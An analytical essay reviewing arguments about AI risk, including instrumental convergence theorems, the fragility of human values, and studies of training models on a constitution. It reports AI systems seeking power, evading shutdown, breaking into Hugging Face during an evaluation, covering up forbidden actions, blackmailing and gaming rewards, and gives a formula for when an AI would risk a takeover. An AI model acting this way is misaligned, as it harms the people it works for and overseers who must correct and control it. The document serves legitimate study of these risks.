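Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's argument. DeepMind's program AlphaZero has one fixed goal, winning, and it plays far better than any human. It does this without searching every possible game, because it learned from practice which moves to consider. An agent can therefore learn what is relevant to its goal without having human values. It also doesn't need to remove every obstacle to become dangerous. Heylighen's claim that language models tend to pick up ordinary human standards from their training text is stronger, though developers also train them further by rewarding results.

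### Whether bad goals are likely

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper calls the step from possible minds to probable ones a "switcheroo" and thinks it may have led people to give AI risk too high a priority.

The complaint is fair, but current training methods give the stronger claim some support. Dung points out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by earning rewards, developers can choose almost any reward and get a system that is good at earning it. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. Their skill did not correct the badly chosen reward. Dung leaves open whether developers could also train broad, real-world ability with almost any reward. If they could not, very capable systems would have a narrower range of goals than simple ones.

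Häggström suggests an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. An AI's goals might drift as it reflects and settle into one of several stable sets, far fewer than orthogonality suggests. Developers would then have to find out which of these sets are good for people and give the AI initial goals close enough to one of the good sets.

### What most goals have in common

An AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous if nearly every goal gives it a reason to take things from people. In its 2013 post, MIRI gives matter and energy as examples of what it might take. MIRI cites Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), whose lists of useful subgoals include staying in existence, keeping one's goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources.

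Yudkowsky adds that, by the orthogonality thesis, an agent can also have a final preference against doing any particular thing, so an AI that loves people "will not want to break you apart for spare atoms". Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to take resources, but its other values may outweigh that reason.

Thorstad bases his criticism on this gap. In defining convergence, Bostrom goes straight from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that this is likely.

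The usual informal argument is that training will produce AIs with badly distorted goals. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that looks for a cure for cancer by giving everyone tumors, so that it can run trials as fast as possible. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. His test shows that the model can give the right answer, but as Dung's professor illustrates, knowing the right answer does not guarantee acting on it. Thorstad is more persuasive when he points out that many well-known examples of distorted goals come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open.

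### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put convergence on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward *R*, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ. They define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

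Here *V\** is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. A state has high power if the agent can do well from there under many different reward functions.

Suppose, for example, that a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. If the rewards are random, each of these four states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice offers at least the same options as another, after relabeling the states, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favor the first choice as favor the second. Shutdown offers only one option, so most shufflings favor avoiding it.

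Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' result concerns agents avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents taking over. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, but only as a conjecture.

Thorstad also shows that the result is easy to reverse. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with ten harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same reasoning, the agent now chooses to count sheep with a probability of 10/13, or about 77%. A clever agent would presumably treat the ten states as one because they are so similar, but that means the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior. This is Thorstad's best objection, because it shows that the result depends on how the modeler divides the world into states.

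Thorstad's remaining objection is that real agents do not get their values by shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doubts that he could easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him much more likely to be a criminal. How far this applies to AI depends on how well training works, which Turner and colleagues do not model.

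### What follows from random goals

J. Dmitri Gallow studied the same question in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025). He gives a rational agent random desires and asks which choices it will tend to make. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's desires and keeping more options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. These biases only make such choices somewhat more likely. Disempowering people could even reduce the agent's options, since it might have fewer others to interact with.

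Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He describes an agent's situation by the lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Given two situations, one of which offers every lottery the other does plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the one with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly would, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

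Such an agent will also take risks to gain power. Suppose it expects a utility of *u* now and *v* if it becomes more powerful, but only *w* if the attempt fails. It will try if the probability of failure is below

$$\frac{v-u}{v-w}$$

For example, an agent that expects a utility of 0.5 now, 0.9 with more power and 0 if its attempt to gain power fails will accept a risk of failure of up to 44%. If it already expects 0.89, it will accept only about 1%. This helps explain why most people never try to rule the world, while a paperclip maximizer might. The maximizer can always use more matter, so it has far more to gain.

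Tarsney concedes that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so his comparisons often cannot rank them. The comparisons predict more when an agent is close to absolute power, because absolute power would let it bring about any lottery, while every other situation offers only some lotteries. His result therefore supports the thesis most if self-improvement takes one AI far ahead of everyone else.

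These results are about agents that consistently pursue a goal, and Tarsney assumes a perfect maximizer of expected utility. He is skeptical of the argument that advanced AI must become one. Katja Grace's objection that "goal-directed" is too vague also applies to these results, because a system could be goal-directed enough to be useful without being the kind of agent they describe.

### Evidence from real systems

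Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether training that rewards correct answers makes a model more inclined to seek power. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, with answers checked automatically. They gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 scenarios, which covered behavior such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and had GPT-4o judge the responses.

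| Stage of training | Share of responses judged power-seeking or deceptive |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checked problems | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 scenarios changed from bad to good and three from good to bad. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The larger 32B model also improved, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

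This is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always bring more power-seeking. The absolute figures are less reliable, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o only 69% of the time on average and 55% at the peak. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If later versions reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off some responses before they reached a plan. A small model describing what it would do is also a poor stand-in for the capable agents the thesis concerns. In addition, power does little to help such a model solve a mathematics problem.

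The agents that broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more capable and acted on real computers. OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the break-in and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

This incident fits the claim that many kinds of agent will pursue power. The agents had an ordinary goal and sought information and access they weren't authorized to have because these seemed useful for achieving it. The incident also counts against Heylighen's confidence that human standards will filter out unacceptable steps. But the evaluation was already about hacking, so a break-in was closer to the assigned work than it would be for most AI systems. The agents' apparent motive was also narrow, and the incident does not show that they would have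 sought power over people.

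## Whether human values are too complex and fragile to specify

People would have little reason to fear a powerful AI that wanted what they want. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI is hard to build because a full description of human values is very long, and a description that leaves one thing out may be almost worthless.

### How long a description would be

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

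$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : T(p) = x\,\}$$

Here *T* is a fixed computer and |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. A million zeros and the first million digits of pi both have low complexity, because a short program can print either. A million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

In the 2013 post, MIRI claims that human preferences are highly complex even after people have reflected on them. The part about reflection is the easiest to dispute. If people thought hard about their values and concluded that only pleasure matters, a description of those values might be fairly short. Yudkowsky thinks people value many things that do not reduce to happiness or reproductive success, but nobody has observed what people would value after ideal reflection.

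Complexity explains why a random goal would almost certainly be a bad one. If coin tosses determine each bit of a goal's description, the chance of getting one particular *n*-bit description is 2^(−n). For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, that is roughly 1 in 10^301. But this counts only exact matches. The odds are better if many slightly different descriptions would also lead to a good future, so the argument depends on fragility as well as complexity.

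The length also depends on what the computer already has. Mathematicians write *K(V | M)* for the shortest program that produces *V* when the computer can use *M*. Let *V* be human values and *M* a trained language model. Then, apart from a small correction,

$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(V \mid M)$$

Human values are still complex, but training has already put much of the information about them into the model, so developers only have to specify which of the model's concepts to use. If a model contained a million separate concepts and one of them was "what people value", 20 bits would be enough to pick it out. Real models do not keep their concepts in a numbered list, so finding the right one is harder than this suggests.

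MIRI's researchers knew that a rule for working out human values from evidence might be much shorter than the values themselves. An Arbital page on value identification calls this plausible, but adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving this problem. He distinguishes three things an AI project might achieve:

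- The AI understands human values.
- Developers have an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- The AI acts to maximize that function.

GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good, and it usually does what they mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use a similar model's answers as an adequate "human value function". An AI's understanding of values would not be enough for this, because the AI might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

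He says MIRI had expected both the function and the motivation to be hard. As evidence he cites the 2013 post and a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that the objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

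Barnett also suggests why MIRI may have overestimated the difficulty. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If that were so, an AI would learn to understand language only shortly before it became uncontrollable, too late for its developers to use that understanding to set its goals. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

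### The replies

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a man whose mother is in a burning building. The man wishes she were farther from the building's center, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. In a preface he added later, Yudkowsky explains that the example shows how much information an AI's goals would have to contain, whatever the AI can understand, and that the example itself is not about AI.

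This answers people who thought MIRI had predicted an AI that would misunderstand what humans want, but Barnett said clearly that he was not one of them. His point was about specifying human values in an explicit function, and MIRI's older papers support him. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". He recalls also warning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. MIRI seems to have worried about both problems.

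The other reply is that most of the work is making an AI act on the right values. Yudkowsky thinks contact with the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad goals. He adds that complexity makes this harder, because developers have to get a detailed pattern into the AI's preferences instead of a single bit. GPT-4's good answers are not evidence that developers can do this.

Soares also objects to equating "human values" with the answers people give to moral questions. A model may correctly answer that a woman in labor needs an ambulance when the car has a flat tire, but that answer doesn't settle which futures are worth creating with unlimited power. People would need long reflection and new ideas to work that out. A powerful AI could also search for outcomes that look good to human judges but aren't, which would make the judges' approval unreliable.

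Barnett has a good answer to part of this. Yudkowsky has said that by "alignment" he means, at minimum, that an AI probably not kill literally everyone, not that it have exact human values. An AI with a limited task may be able to meet that standard without a theory of the ideal future, and ordinary moral judgment might be enough if the AI reliably acted on it.

Barnett therefore showed that one part of the problem had become much easier than MIRI's writings implied, because developers no longer have to write down common sense. MIRI's replies show that this does not settle whether an AI will act on what it knows, or whether its judgment will stay reliable when a much more capable system searches for errors in it.

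Later models have made the difference between these questions clearer. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and those that a median human would, but he was still very worried about future systems. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. An inability to recognize such actions as wrong is unlikely to explain this behavior.

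### One missing value out of ten

Yudkowsky compares specifying human values to dialing a telephone number, where one wrong digit reaches an unrelated person. The comparison assumes that a small error ruins the result, which is what it is supposed to show. A small error can matter less in other cases. For example, getting the last digit of a street address wrong may lead to the house next door.

His example of boredom is better. He imagines aliens who share almost all human values but get bored much less easily. They might spend most of their computing power replaying a single perfect experience, with slightly different pixel colors each time. The experience could be entirely good by human standards, but the future would still lack nearly everything that makes a civilization worth having.

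Suppose a good future has ten dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI's goals include only nine of them. The AI raises those nine to 1 and lets the tenth fall to 0, because any resources spent on the tenth could go to the others. The future keeps 90% of its possible value if total value is the average of the scores, but none if it is their product.

The result also depends on how hard the AI optimizes. The table starts from a world in which all ten scores are 0.9 and compares two AIs with the same missing dimension:

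| | Starting world | Mild optimization | Extreme optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine included dimensions | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The missing dimension | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value as an average | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Value as a product | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 |

Even when value is the product of several factors, the mild AI improves the world and the extreme AI destroys all value, although their goals are equally incomplete.

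Some dimensions of human value are probably indispensable, and others are not. Losing all music would be sad but would leave much of value, while losing consciousness or variety might leave almost nothing of value. MIRI claims only that several dimensions are indispensable, which is plausible. It also describes Friendly AI as a threshold to reach rather than a series of 10% improvements. That follows if developers are likely to miss an indispensable dimension and the AI optimizes hard enough to remove it.

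### When fragility matters

Katja Grace doubts both conditions. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* she argues that a system that learns values from examples will make different mistakes from a person who writes them down. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has seen many faces produces ones that are slightly odd but still recognizably faces. She also points out that an AI may not take over abruptly. If people can keep correcting it, the outcome depends on whether they fix its faults faster than its influence grows.

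Alexander Turner reviewed Grace's essay and thought the debate conflated two questions. He measures fragility by how much worse the outcome gets when an agent's goals change slightly. That depends on which changes count as slight and on what the agent then does. People who expect one AI to maximize a fixed function will therefore call value fragile, while people who expect many correctable systems will not, even if they agree about human values.

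He mentions a result that makes this precise. If an AI's reward function differs from the true one by at most ε in every state, an AI that optimizes it perfectly loses at most 2ε per time step, because it can overrate its own plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. So an error that is small in every state does little harm. In the example above, the error is large in some worlds. The AI's goals look accurate in ordinary worlds, where the missing dimension scores well anyway, but they give the highest score to a world whose true value is 0, and a maximizer will look for that kind of world.

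This is a problem for Grace's argument about faces. A model that generates typical faces stays close to its examples, but an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring case, which may be nothing like those examples. Her point about correction is stronger, since people would have a chance to notice the missing dimension falling before it reached zero.

Joseph Carlsmith argues that the fragility of human values bears most directly on what an AI would do with the world after taking over. If taking over were extremely easy, fragility would matter much less to whether the AI did so, because even an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a world run by people might take control for the remaining 1%.

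Fragility becomes important again if a takeover is difficult. An AI whose values differ slightly from human ones may see almost no value in a future that people have optimized, just as people may see almost none in a future optimized by the AI. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. By Tarsney's formula, it will accept up to a 1% risk of failure if it values the human future at 0.99, and up to a 90% risk if it values that future at 0.1. People could make a takeover attempt less likely by credibly promising to share the future with AIs, especially if an AI could get most of what it wants from a small share of resources.

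Carlsmith also thinks the paperclip maximizer makes fragility look more obvious than it is. An AI with slightly odd ideas of being helpful, harmless and honest is much closer to what people want than a paperclip maximizer is, and it is less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before the difference became disastrous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives could reliably reject chances to seize power, but he shares their alarm at having to rely on this.

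### Working out what people would want

Yudkowsky proposes indirect normativity because direct goals such as "make people happy" go wrong. An AI with that goal needs some test for happiness, and the surest way to score highest on almost any such test is to stimulate people's brains directly. Programmers could forbid that, but the AI would then look for the next best method, and programmers can forbid only the methods they think of.

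An indirectly normative AI would start out uncertain about what people would want if they were ideally informed, and it would study them to find out. One way to write its choice is to give each action *a* the score

$$\sum_{V} P(V \mid D) \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here each *V* is a hypothesis about what people would want after this idealization, *D* is the evidence about them, and *o* is an outcome. The programmers specify what counts as evidence and how to idealize people, and leave the AI to discover *V*.

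This is why Yudkowsky hopes that it would not matter much if one project's researchers were somewhat kinder than another's. Two projects that apply the same procedure to the same people should get the same answer. If the researchers instead wrote a list of goals, the AI would inherit their blind spots.

But the two projects might choose different procedures. Each would have to decide whose wishes count, how to combine conflicting ones, and what it means to think better while remaining the same person. Carlsmith points out that it is a separate question whether people who start with slightly different values would agree after reflection. If they would not, indirect normativity would still be fragile, because small choices in the procedure could lead to very different futures.

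Soares makes a related argument that telling a superintelligence to do whatever a language model's simulated human would approve of is riskier than pointing it at a careful real human, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could grow into large differences. He still thinks some form of indirection is probably the right way to describe what is good.

### Written constitutions

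Anthropic now trains its Claude models with a constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. This resembles indirect normativity in that the document can be short, because it relies on concepts the model has already learned. But the people who write it tell the model directly what they think good conduct is. Nobody calculates what humanity would want after ideal reflection, so the writers' kindness and judgment matter a great deal.

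A constitution also has no effect unless training makes the model act on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of doing this. They put models in fictional situations where an AI could pursue its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training:

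| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set, even though it never showed an AI facing a temptation of its own. The advice's quality mattered a lot, and the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

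These results fit the idea that a trained model already contains much of what developers want and needs fairly little further training to act on it. They also suggest that this training can leave some of the model's behavior unchanged. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believes. Training may have attached good values to a character that the model does not always play.

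Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. They cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment from experience rather than a measurement. It is compatible with the better results for advice and constitutional documents, which the researchers found by trying many kinds of training.

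Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measure. If developers leave out a value because nobody has thought of it, the agents will have no test for detecting the omission.
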